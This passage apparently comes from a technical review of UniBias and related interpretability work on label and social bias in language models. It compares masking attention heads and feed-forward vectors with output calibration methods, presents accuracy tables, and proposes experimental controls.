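Changes in wording can affect the components found much more for one behaviour than for another. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) used edge attribution patching to study social bias in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-2. For nationality bias, the most important edges hardly overlapped between "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", although the two prompts mean almost the same thing. For gender bias, there was substantial overlap between the edges for sentences about a doctor who made a mistake and those for sentences about a doctor who performed a miracle.

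Prompts with similar meanings therefore did not always have similar edges. The gender sentences have the same structure word for word, while "As expected" adds a new opening, so the form of the prompt may matter more than its meaning. Label bias could also depend on the template, but the five UniBias runs did not test this because they varied only the choice of demonstrations.

### Other tasks, scoring rules and models

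Chandna and colleagues found little or no overlap between the edges for nationality and those for gender. Within each type of bias, however, the edges for positive and negative bias (or male and female) overlapped considerably. As with the recency head, the same parts of the model may be involved in opposite preferences. Their score is an absolute value, so it cannot show whether an edge pushed in the same direction in both cases.

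Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, compared such overlaps with chance. They studied how models continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them", and selected the 300 highest-scoring edges for each kind of sentence. In Llama-2 7B, the two sets shared 51% of their edges, compared with 0.05% for random sets drawn from the 542,257 candidates. In Llama-3 8B, they shared 33%.

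This baseline has the same weakness as drawing heads from the whole model, because the important edges were concentrated in certain layers. But a rough baseline is good enough here. Even if all the important edges came from a sixteenth of the candidates, chance overlap would rise only to about 0.9%, far below the observed 51%. The choice of baseline matters much more for a few heads with three flags out of five, where it can decide the result.

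The scoring rule can change a circuit more than new data does. Méloux and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Llama model, varying how they combined the scores and what they substituted for each edge. For the task about dates, one setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common.

Heads with the same number in different models have no special connection, so only roles can recur. Gao and Gao found that different heads played the same roles in three models, and the layers that mattered most in Liu's patching experiments also differed between Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. A model and its fine-tuned version can be compared more directly because each head keeps its number.

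The results for fine-tuned models vary widely. Prama and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the works of Shakespeare, which are unrelated to the bias prompts. GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top edges for sentences about "us", while Llama-2 7B kept 2%. Chandna and colleagues also saw the edges change after training on Shakespeare, although they say the bias itself did not change. By contrast, Gao and Gao report that the heads that retrieve labels in a base model still do so after instruction tuning.

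These results are compatible, because a head can keep its role while the ranking of its connections changes. They also involve different behaviours and kinds of training. Running UniBias on both Llama-2 7B and its chat version, with the same demonstrations and support sets, would show whether the eight common heads are still found after fine-tuning.

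## What masking the components achieves, and how it differs from correcting the output scores

After UniBias identifies the biased components, it masks them while the model processes a prompt. It multiplies the output of each biased attention head by zero and sets the coefficient of each biased feed-forward vector to zero. The model's weights don't change, and labelling a query takes no longer than before.

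Whether a head is flagged depends only on its output at the last position, but the mask probably covers the whole prompt. Zhou and colleagues mention no separate masks for different positions, and similar code in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) acts at every token. If the mask does cover the whole prompt, it also removes the head's output at the demonstrations, which later heads might have used.

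Calibration corrects the label probabilities the model outputs and does not change the model's internals. Zhou and colleagues compared UniBias with contextual, domain-context and prototypical calibration. They did not include batch calibration, although its purpose is the closest to that of their own threshold search.

### Four ways to correct the output scores

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, divides each label's probability by the probability that the label gets when a content-free string replaces the query:

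$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{p(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}$$

In practice, the denominator is an average over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. If "N/A" is the only input used and the model gives it a 61.8% probability of Positive, the division subtracts 0.48 nats from every margin. A review with a 60% probability of Positive has a margin of 0.41, so its label changes to Negative.

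Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with 20 strings r_j of random words from the task's own unlabelled texts:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} p(y \mid r_j, C)}$$

Because the strings use the task's vocabulary, the denominator also reflects domain-label bias. Fei and colleagues tested their method on three Twitter datasets (hate, irony and offensive language) with eight demonstrations. GPT-J's average macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, was 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with their method.

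Both methods can go wrong when the query consists of two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model sees two identical texts and leans towards "entailment", so the correction is biased too. Random words can also seem related by chance.

Batch calibration avoids made-up inputs. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch of M real queries and subtracts the result:

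$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\log p(y \mid x, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(y \mid x_i, C)\right]$$

With two labels, this correction subtracts the batch's average margin, which is a good estimate of b(C) only if the classes are roughly balanced. Suppose an unbiased model gives positive reviews an average margin of 2 and negative ones −2, and 90% of the batch is positive. The batch's average margin is then 1.6, so the correction would label as negative every positive review with a margin below 1.6.

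Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, look for clusters instead. They collect the vector z of label log-probabilities for a set of unlabelled texts and fit a mixture of normal distributions, one for each of the c classes:

$$P(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{c} \alpha_n\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_n, \Sigma_n)$$

The method then pairs each cluster with a label to maximize the sum of the clusters' average log-probabilities for their own labels. For a new query, it finds the cluster under which the query's z is most likely, ignoring the cluster sizes α_n, and assigns that cluster's label.

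Contextual, domain-context and batch calibration each subtract one fixed number per label from the log-probabilities, so they differ only in how they estimate those numbers. Prototypical calibration can draw a curved boundary. But if it were fitted to the margin alone and the two clusters had equal spread, the boundary would lie halfway between their averages, which is equivalent to subtracting a fixed number from the margin.

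### Accuracy on twelve datasets

Zhou and colleagues used one demonstration per class and repeated each test with five sets of demonstrations. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Llama-2 7B. "Vectors" and "Heads" are UniBias with only the feed-forward vectors or only the attention heads masked.

| Dataset | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Vectors | Heads | UniBias |
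|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.22 | 92.24 | 94.15 | 93.90 | 94.17 | 94.22 | 94.54 |
| MR | 89.37 | 91.77 | 92.35 | 91.39 | 91.78 | 92.61 | 92.19 |
| CR (product reviews) | 91.54 | 92.13 | 92.61 | 91.97 | 92.57 | 91.49 | 92.61 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five grades) | 46.97 | 51.36 | 51.92 | 55.41 | 47.09 | 52.68 | 53.79 |
| AG News | 85.59 | 83.54 | 89.08 | 86.81 | 85.52 | 86.25 | 88.29 |
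| TREC | 72.92 | 76.44 | 77.16 | 74.92 | 73.04 | 80.68 | 80.80 |
| MNLI (implication, three labels) | 53.83 | 53.36 | 52.19 | 45.38 | 54.59 | 52.83 | 54.97 |
| RTE | 66.21 | 64.33 | 65.49 | 62.59 | 67.33 | 66.55 | 67.65 |
| WiC (same word sense or not) | 50.00 | 52.19 | 52.40 | 57.11 | 50.88 | 52.76 | 53.71 |
| COPA | 67.60 | 67.80 | 60.40 | 67.80 | 69.20 | 68.50 | 69.00 |
| ARC | 51.90 | 53.10 | 53.00 | 40.40 | 51.92 | 53.00 | 53.10 |
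| MMLU | 41.73 | 43.72 | 43.57 | 34.12 | 42.62 | 44.67 | 44.83 |
| Average | 67.07 | 68.49 | 68.70 | 66.81 | 68.39 | 69.69 | 70.46 |

UniBias has the best average, but a calibration method matches or beats it on half of the datasets. Domain-context calibration beats it on AG News and MR and matches it on CR, prototypical calibration beats it on SST-5 and WiC, and contextual calibration matches it on ARC. Choosing the best calibration method for each dataset would give an average of 70.11. This overstates how well calibration performs, because the choice uses the test results, but it suggests that a well-estimated offset could achieve most of UniBias's gain.

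With Llama-2 13B, UniBias raised average accuracy from 72.54 to 75.51. Average accuracy was 73.06 with contextual calibration, 72.56 with prototypical calibration and 72.08 with domain-context calibration. At least one calibration method again beat UniBias on AG News, MR, SST-5 and TREC. On AG News, UniBias slightly lowered accuracy, from 89.14 to 88.68. COPA, which has 100 test questions, accounted for 44% of UniBias's total gain over the uncorrected model.

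Most of UniBias's lead over domain-context calibration comes from tasks in which the model compares several texts. MNLI, RTE, WiC and COPA account for 70% of the lead with the 7B model and 85% with the 13B model. Zhou, Wan and colleagues say that content-free inputs estimate the bias poorly on such tasks. UniBias may therefore have done better because it measured the bias on real queries, rather than because it worked inside the model. Batch calibration also uses real queries, so it would have been a useful comparison.

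Prototypical calibration did much worse here than in the original paper, where Han and colleagues report an average gain of 13 percentage points. Most of the shortfall is on MNLI, ARC and MMLU, which Han and colleagues did not test. Zhou, Wan and colleagues suspect that the clusters become unstable with more classes.

UniBias also made accuracy depend less on the choice of demonstrations. With the 7B model, the standard deviation across the five demonstration sets, averaged over the twelve datasets, fell from 3.19 to 1.59 points. Domain-context calibration did almost as well, at 1.63. With the 13B model, UniBias had a clearer advantage, at 1.78 compared with 2.25 for domain-context calibration and 3.39 without correction.

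Zhou and colleagues also changed the demonstrations and the wording of the template on SST-2, and the order of the demonstrations on AG News. The uncorrected 7B model's accuracy varied by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on what they changed. With UniBias, it always varied by less than 4 points. They did not show how much calibration would have reduced this variation.

A small spread in accuracy is not always a good sign. On WiC, the uncorrected 7B model had an accuracy of 50.00 with a standard deviation of only 0.16, as one would expect if it gave nearly every query the same label.

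### Why removing a constant push is like moving the cut-off

UniBias selects components whose contribution hardly changes between queries. If a component adds the same amount to every margin, removing it shifts every margin equally, as calibration does.

To see when this holds exactly, write the margin as m(x) = N(x)/s(x), where N is the sum of all components' contributions before the final rescaling and s is the scale. Suppose a component contributes D(x) to N. Masking it removes D(x) and may also change what later components add, by an amount R(x). The scale becomes s′(x), so the new margin is

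$$m'(x) = \frac{N(x) - D(x) + R(x)}{s'(x)}$$

The model answers "positive" when this is above zero. The new scale is always positive, so it affects how confident the model is but not which label wins. Dividing the numerator by the old scale instead gives the same condition in terms of the original margin:

$$m(x) > \frac{D(x) - R(x)}{s(x)}$$

Masking the component therefore has the same effect on the answers as raising the cut-off from zero to the value on the right. If that value is the same for every query, a fixed offset gives exactly the same answers. A mask can do something different only if D, R or s varies with the query. (This applies to Llama-2. GPT-2 and GPT-J add a fixed bias after the normalisation, so in those models the new scale can matter too.)

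The steady feed-forward vector in the earlier worked example adds between 1.52 and 1.68 to the gap between the two labels before rescaling. Subtracting a constant 1.6 differs from masking the vector by at most 0.08, so the two corrections would disagree only on queries that end up very close to the cut-off.

In the earlier example with heads A and C and vector B, changes in the scale made head A contribute 1.26 nats on the negative review and 0.80 on the positive one, an average of 1.03. The table compares masking head A with subtracting 1.03 from every margin. It also includes a mildly negative review, for which head C writes (−0.75, 0.75).

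| Query | Original margin | Head A masked | 1.03 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative review | +0.63 | −0.89 | −0.40 |
| Positive review | +1.60 | +1.41 | +0.57 |
| Mildly negative review | +1.15 | −0.33 | +0.11 |

The two corrections agree on the first two reviews. On the mildly negative review, head A contributes 1.31 nats, so subtracting 1.03 is not enough to correct the answer. The example exaggerates the effect because head A makes up a large part of the stream. Real models have so many components that one head should rarely matter this much.

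Masking a component also removes its effect on later layers, which is the most plausible way for a mask to do more than add an offset to the output scores. But if that effect is the same on every query, the result is still an offset.

Suppose instead that a head adds 1.0 to N on every query, and a later head responds by subtracting 0.6 on positive reviews and adding 0.2 on negative ones. Masking the first head then lowers N by 0.4 on positive reviews and by 1.2 on negative ones. This moves the classes 0.8 further apart, which a fixed offset cannot do. If the later head responded in the opposite way, masking would move the classes closer together and make the model worse at the task.

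A similar effect could start at the demonstrations. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so a component's output at the demonstrations does not depend on the query that follows them. But later heads at the answer position can read more or less from each demonstration depending on the query.

It is also hard to predict how later layers react to a value as unusual as zero. Ahmad and colleagues found that the proportional reactions levelled off once they pushed a component well past its value on the opposite prompt. If a coefficient is 1.9 on one prompt and 2.1 on the other, zero is 20 times as far from the midpoint as either value. The low variance test therefore selects components for which masking is an extreme change.

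### An experiment that could tell them apart

The deciding test would replace the mask with a fixed offset of equal size. A researcher would run UniBias as usual, then measure how much the mask changes each label's average log-probability on the support set:

$$\delta_y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log p_{\text{intact}}(y \mid x_k, C) - \log p_{\text{masked}}(y \mid x_k, C)\right]$$

Subtracting δ_y from the intact model's log-probabilities on new queries shifts their average by the same amount as the mask, but leaves every component active. If this corrected model and the masked model give nearly the same answers, the mask works as an offset. If the masked model is more accurate, masking does something useful that an offset cannot. Comparing the answers query by query matters because two corrections can have the same accuracy but make different errors.

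Two more conditions would help explain a difference:

- Replacing each flagged component with its average output removes its variation between queries but keeps its average push.
- Subtracting that average output from the final residual stream removes the direct push, but lets later layers read the component as before.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) offers another control, which is to replace a component with the constant that gives the lowest loss. The paper argues that any further loss from using zero or a random value instead comes from giving the later layers misleading input, rather than from removing information. If the fitted constant balanced the labels as well as zero did and gave higher accuracy, masking with zero would be lowering accuracy unnecessarily.

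No study appears to have compared UniBias with a fixed offset in this way, or with the even simpler baseline of subtracting each label's average logit on the support set. That subtraction would make the averages exactly equal without any search, whereas a mask can overshoot because it removes whole components.

The SST-2 results fit the offset explanation well. Masking only vectors, masking only heads and domain-context calibration all bring accuracy to between 94.15% and 94.22%, and full UniBias reaches 94.54%, about three more correct answers out of 872. These different interventions would give such similar results if each only moved the cut-off to about the right place. A single offset also repaired most of the collapsed conditions in Guo and Yuan's experiments.

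TREC and SST-5 are harder to interpret. Masking vectors raised accuracy by only 0.12 points on each, while masking heads raised it by 7.76 points on TREC and 5.71 on SST-5. With five or six labels, a correction needs several offsets, and the flagged vectors may not have pushed in the right combination of directions. Masking heads also beat every calibration method on TREC with the 7B model. Masking may have improved how the model separates the classes, or the calibration methods may have estimated the offsets poorly.

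### Costs and side effects

Calibration needs only the probabilities of the label words. The 2026 survey of calibration methods in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* lists batch and domain-context calibration among those that do not need hidden states. UniBias has to read and change activations inside the model, so it cannot run on a model available only through an ordinary API.

UniBias also needs more preparation than the calibration methods. For each new set of demonstrations, contextual calibration takes three extra runs of the model and domain-context calibration takes 20. Batch calibration takes none, because it reuses the outputs for the queries. On SST-2, UniBias needs 160 runs for the feed-forward vectors alone, as well as a balanced support set.

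This computation grows quickly when each query gets its own demonstrations. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) says that even calibrating separately for each query takes too much computation to be practical in that setting. A fixed mask, such as the one for the eight common heads, avoids repeating the search.

Calibration also has problems. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration hardly helped Llama-2 and made the bias worse after instruction tuning. Domain-context calibration mostly failed on instruction-tuned models with eight or more demonstrations. They got better results by estimating the offset from the demonstrations, removing each one from the prompt in turn and having the model label it. This method needs no extra data, and with 8 or 16 demonstrations it left less bias than fine-tuning did, but accuracy still differed substantially between classes.

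Calibration also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it cannot correct free text. A mask can stay in place while the model generates free text, although UniBias still needs label words to find the components to mask. The masked components may have other uses, and Zhou and colleagues tested their masks only on classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the effect on the model's other abilities is unknown.

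*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* warns that masking can remove useful features, and its results show that masking can reduce accuracy even on the task it is meant to improve. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the paper's seven benchmarks. Like PriDe, CalibraEval corrects the output probabilities. It learns a correction that keeps a judge's verdict the same when the two responses swap places.

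| Model | No correction | UniBias | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9 | 62.9 | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 74.7 |

On Qwen3-8B, UniBias lowered accuracy on three of the four judging benchmarks. An offset of the wrong size could also lower accuracy, by making the model favour one position. The model would then give the same verdict in both orders only for the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, and it should be right about a larger share of those pairs.

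The share of consistent verdicts that were correct fell from 90% to 86% on RewardBench and from 88% to 82% on MT-Bench, which suggests that the mask also weakened the model's ability to compare responses. But the share rose from 96% to 97% on PreferenceBench and from 36% to 57% on JudgeBench, so an offset of the wrong size remains a possible explanation on those two benchmarks.

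## What finding a biased component does and does not establish

Calling an attention head biased can mean that its output favours one label whatever the query, that removing it reduces the model's bias, that the bias originates in it, or that it plays the same role in other prompts. One of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
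|---|---|---|
| The head's output favours a label | A clear average push in one direction over a balanced set of queries | An average push near zero |
| Removing the head reduces the bias | A smaller b(C) on new queries, compared with masking similar random heads | Random masks that do equally well |
| The bias begins in the head | A push that remains when its inputs come from a run without the bias | A push that disappears or reverses with its inputs |
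| The head has the same role in other prompts | The same kind of push, such as towards the last label, with new demonstrations and label words | A push that changes its character |

### A head that passes on an earlier bias

Suppose the last demonstration in a sentiment prompt is positive. An early head E writes 2 into a residual-stream dimension that doesn't directly affect either label's score, whereas after a negative review it would write −2. A later head F multiplies the value in that dimension by 0.6 and adds the result to the margin in favour of "positive". A feed-forward vector G does the same with a factor of 0.4. Ignoring the final rescaling, b(C) is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0.

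| Masked | Remaining bias | Could UniBias flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +2.0 | |
| E | 0 | No, because both its label logits are zero |
| F | +0.8 | Yes |
| G | +1.2 | Yes |
| F and G | 0 | Yes, both |

UniBias could remove the entire bias by masking F and G, even though the bias began in E. To find E, a researcher would have to change F's input. If F's push reverses when E's output is replaced with its output from a prompt that ends with a negative review, F only passes the preference on.

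Real models also have such chains. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found two heads that write the query's class for later heads to use. Yu and Ananiadou attribute the order effect they could not remove to shallow layers. All eight heads on the common list for Llama-2 7B are in the second half of the model, so any of them could be acting on a preference formed in earlier layers.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe UniBias as addressing the "root causes" of label bias. They argue that heads and feed-forward vectors contain nearly all the model's parameters, so biased behaviour must originate in them. That may be true of the components as a whole, but the argument does not show which ones the bias comes from, since E, F and G in the example are all heads or feed-forward vectors.

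### An audit of heads linked to social bias

Even showing that a head's score measures bias can be hard. The best-documented case of this difficulty concerns social bias in free text, which is a different problem from label bias.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffHeads in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. They asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and requested either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. A second language model classified each answer as fair or unfair. DiffHeads scores each head by how strongly its output aligns with a vector computed from the answer, then masks the heads that score highly for unfair answers but not for fair ones. When the models answered single questions directly, masking these heads lowered the share of unfair answers from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from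 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam rebuilt the method for the same two models and tested whether the scores reflected answer length. Alam mapped the heads once by comparing unfair answers with fair ones, and once by comparing long answers with short ones in the same data, ignoring fairness. The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so the "unfair" heads were largely the heads with low scores for long answers. An obvious explanation is that naming a group takes fewer words than declining to choose.

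Alam then changed answer length directly. Qwen answered the same 60 questions under the two original prompts, a third that called for a detailed answer, and a fourth that called for a single short sentence. The ten selected heads stayed the same. Across all four prompts, their score still correlated with length at −0.76. Within each prompt, that correlation ranged from −0.68 to +0.22, while the correlation with the unfair label was always positive. Under the short-answer prompt, length explained 1% of the variance in the score.

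The 1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the short answers averaged only ten tokens and could not vary much in length. The ranking of the prompts by score is more convincing. The short answers and the step-by-step answers (about 384 tokens) both scored high, while the detailed answers (about 165 tokens) scored low. If the score followed length, the detailed answers would have scored between the other two.

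The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the fairness label. The prompts differ in wording, format and the position of the instruction, so the experiment does not identify which difference matters. It also does not show that the heads track fairness. Under the short-answer prompt, the unfair label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 answers, partly because Alam's labelling rule checks for those names.

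Alam also masked the heads on 80 new questions. Each model has two selected sets, one for each reading of the ambiguous scoring step. The random sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set in the same row.

| Model | Reference used in the scoring | Unfair answers, intact | Selected heads masked | Random sets masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 64.1% to 100% |
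| Qwen | Matching layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | |
| Llama | Matching layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 60.3% to 88.6% |
| Llama | Final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | |

In the last row's run, 31% of the answers were too damaged or unclear to classify, and Alam excluded the run despite its apparent success. No other selected set reduced unfairness. Some random sets lowered unfairness by more than ten points and others raised it by more than fifteen, so a study with only one random set could have supported almost any conclusion. Han, Song and colleagues report one random baseline per setting.

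Alam's version used 60 questions to find the heads instead of the original's 2,516, along with compressed models and a different judge, so it could have missed a real effect. To check this, Alam masked the opposite selection, the heads that score highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Across the two models, this turned 21 fair answers unfair and no unfair answers fair, so the test can detect a change. It is less clear that the score identifies meaningful heads in Qwen, because under an earlier version of the labelling rule, masking the opposite selection turned 9 of Qwen's answers unfair, while masking one random set turned 19 unfair.

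### Which of these faults apply to label bias

The problem with length does not apply to UniBias. It reads label logits at one position before the model writes anything, and the possible answers are fixed label words, so there is no generated answer to measure and it needs no judge. It also keeps the demonstrations constant while the query changes. Alam recommends both fixed candidate answers and a constant prompt to repair the social-bias method.

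If the prompt is held constant and ends with a positive review, a preference for "positive" can't be distinguished from a preference for the last label unless the researcher also tests the demonstrations in reverse order. Group names and unfair labels coincided in a similar way in Alam's data.

Damage to the model can also look like an improvement in both settings. A masked model that gives each of two label words a probability of 0.1%, and the rest to unrelated tokens, has perfectly balanced label scores. A model that has lost all information about the query also has balanced scores. Reporting the total probability of the label words and the average margin for each class would reveal either problem.

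DiffHeads uses the same kind of fairness judgement to select heads and to evaluate the result. UniBias partly avoids this circularity because it selects masks by how well they balance the label logits and evaluates them by accuracy on test queries.

### Random masks that happen to help

UniBias has no random-head control, and the spread in Alam's results is not unusual. *Inherited Heads* (2026) also reports a wide spread in one audio language model, where five random sets of 29 heads, all matched by layer, gave steering accuracies from 0.8% to 65%. In another model, five sets of 34 heads gave 13% to 16%. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) originally reported 36% for Pythia-1B from a single random set, but eight further sets averaged 8%, close to the intact model's 4%.

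The threshold search makes a random control especially important. Suppose a prompt has a bias of +1.0 nat, and random masks change it by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 nats. A single random mask has a 16% chance of at least halving the bias. Keeping the best of four masks raises that chance to 50%, and keeping the best of 20 raises it to 97%.

Testing on new queries does not show that the masked heads caused the original bias, because the chosen mask shifts the margin and would improve results on those queries even if the heads had nothing to do with the bias. A fair control has to select from random sets of heads using the same search, with as many candidates as UniBias had.

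The number of random sets also limits how strong the result can be. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses the formula

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

where B is the number of random sets and k is how many do at least as well as the selected one. Even if none does, 20 sets cannot give a p-value below 0.048, while 1,000 sets can reach 0.001.

Huang selected five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered for copying a word from earlier in the prompt. On new examples, removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an effect. But the heads did not clearly matter more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger run), so removing them may simply disrupt the model in general.

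Huang's random sets took little compute because they reused the effects of removing heads one at a time. That would not work for label bias, where removing heads together can have a much larger effect, as it did for the brake heads in Llama-3.2-3B.

### A role in one prompt and a role in another

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four results that researchers often treat as one. A head is necessary if removing it disrupts the behaviour, and decodable if a simple classifier can read the relevant information from its output. The head passes a repair test if putting its original output back in the same prompt restores the behaviour, and a transfer test if copying its output into another prompt produces the behaviour there.

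The experiments cover arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.88 nats, but by at most 0.49 nats on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt reversed 82% of the harm. The heads also contained readable information about the task.

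The transfer test, by contrast, showed that the head was moving general context between prompts, not the operation. Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, and the answer to the addition problem became more likely by 1.21 nats. Copying from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised the score by even more, 1.34 nats, so the first increase does not show that the head transferred addition.

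In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads passed the repair test, but none passed the transfer test. The full test covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and task. Quirke's method transferred a known task vector into a prompt that left the task open, but not into one with a contrary instruction. The failures therefore do not prove that the heads lack transferable information.

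In a transfer test of a suspected recency head, a researcher would copy the head's output from a prompt that ends with a positive review into one that ends with a negative review. This should move the margin towards "positive". As a control, the researcher would copy the output from a prompt with different demonstrations that also ends with a negative review, which should have little effect. If both copies move the margin equally, the head carries something other than the last label.

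A fixed mask that helps with many prompts, such as the one for the eight common heads, is weaker evidence of a shared role, because the heads could be doing different things in each prompt.

### Self-repair can hide a head's contribution

A head may contribute to the bias even if masking it changes little. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads:

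$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a token's logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several model families, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Some self-repair occurs because later components stop counteracting the removed head, as in Ahmad and colleagues' account. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to two heads that normally suppress copied words. Brake heads could have the same effect on label bias.

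The final normalisation also accounts for part of the gap between a head's direct effect and the effect of removing it. Suppose the components add up to a margin of 3, which normalisation divides by a scale of 2 to give a final margin of 1.5 nats. A head that supplies 1 of the 3 has a direct effect of 0.5. Removing it leaves 2, but if the scale also falls to 1.8, the final margin is 1.11, a drop of only 0.39, even though no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, and treat the figure as a rough guide.

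In Llama-2, later components can change the answer by compensating for masked heads, although a change of scale cannot. A UniBias search could therefore reject a group of heads that pushes towards one label, because masking the group leaves the final scores uneven.

UniBias replaces a head's output with zero, which tends to disturb the normalisation scale more than replacing it with a typical value. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero-ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

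### Finding a location and choosing where to intervene

The best place to change a behaviour may not be where it begins. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact, they added noise to the subject's name and then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers. The more this restored the probability of the right answer, the more information about the fact those layers seemed to hold. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

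The recovery scores hardly predicted where editing worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the scores raised this to 94.8%. The scores predicted success better when the editing task resembled the test, with the same noise and the right answer as the goal, but the choice of layer remained a far better predictor.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the result of an edit depends on how researchers locate the fact being edited. Edits were more robust at the places where the model first retrieves the fact than at components with a large direct effect on the output. UniBias looks for components with a direct effect on the label words. If label bias behaves like factual knowledge, which no one has shown, UniBias may be masking later steps in the process that produces the bias.

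In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that the location was right. They studied 16 heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness. A simple edit worked much better on these heads than on random ones, but when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, five matched fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers.

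A mask can only remove what a head writes, so it is much less flexible than a trained edit. A successful mask is therefore better evidence about the head than a successful trained edit. The threshold search restores some of that flexibility by choosing among several masks.

### What the results support

The best argument for UniBias is its performance on test data. The search uses neither the test queries nor accuracy to choose a mask, yet average accuracy rose in both Llama-2 models and varied less between sets of demonstrations. This is good evidence that masking the selected group reduces a harmful bias.

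An accuracy gain from masking a group of heads is weaker evidence about the individual heads than about the group, because some of them may have no effect. It also does not show where the bias begins, since masking F and G in the earlier example would improve accuracy as much as masking E. A fixed offset, or a random mask that happened to shift the margin by the right amount, could also produce much of the gain.

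Masking a fixed list of eight heads helped on all six tasks. This result is harder to attribute to a lucky search, because Zhou and colleagues did not choose a new mask for each prompt. If the five prompts for a task had biases in opposite directions, a mask that always pushed predictions the same way could not correct them all. But the reported results do not include the direction of each prompt's bias, so the mask may still be pushing predictions the same way every time.

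### Controls for a future study

A study of Llama-2 7B or a newer model could test each claim with the following controls.

1. **Check the mask.** Huang found code that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the model had already mixed the heads together. Its results had almost no correlation with those of a correct mask (r = 0.06), and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. The mask should act on the head's values before the output matrix combines them, and a test should confirm that the other heads in the layer keep their values.
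2. **Separate the data.** Use different queries to find the components, choose the thresholds and measure the result. The final test should also have new demonstrations, each set in both orders.
3. **Measure margins as well as accuracy.** Report b(C) in nats, the difference between the classes' average margins, and the total probability of the label words. Accuracy can stay the same while all three change.
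4. **Search among random masks too.** Draw at least 250 groups of random candidate sets, with the same number of heads per layer as the UniBias candidates, and keep the most balanced set from each group. Report the whole distribution of results. Some of the random heads should also resemble the flagged ones in the size of their label logits, just as *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) matches random heads by how much they attend to an image.
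5. **Mask the opposite group.** Select heads that pass the same tests but push against the model's bias. Masking them should make the bias larger. If it does not, the scores do not predict what masking will do.
6. **Replace outputs in more than one way.** Compare zeros with average outputs and with outputs from other prompts, and repeat each test with the normalisation held fixed. Include the fixed offset as a further comparison.
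7. **Change the inputs of flagged heads.** Take the outputs of earlier components from a run with the demonstrations reversed, and check whether the flagged head's push reverses. Do this separately for what determines its attention and for what it copies.
8. **Copy outputs between prompts.** Use pairs of prompts that differ in the last label, pairs that share it, and pairs with different label words.
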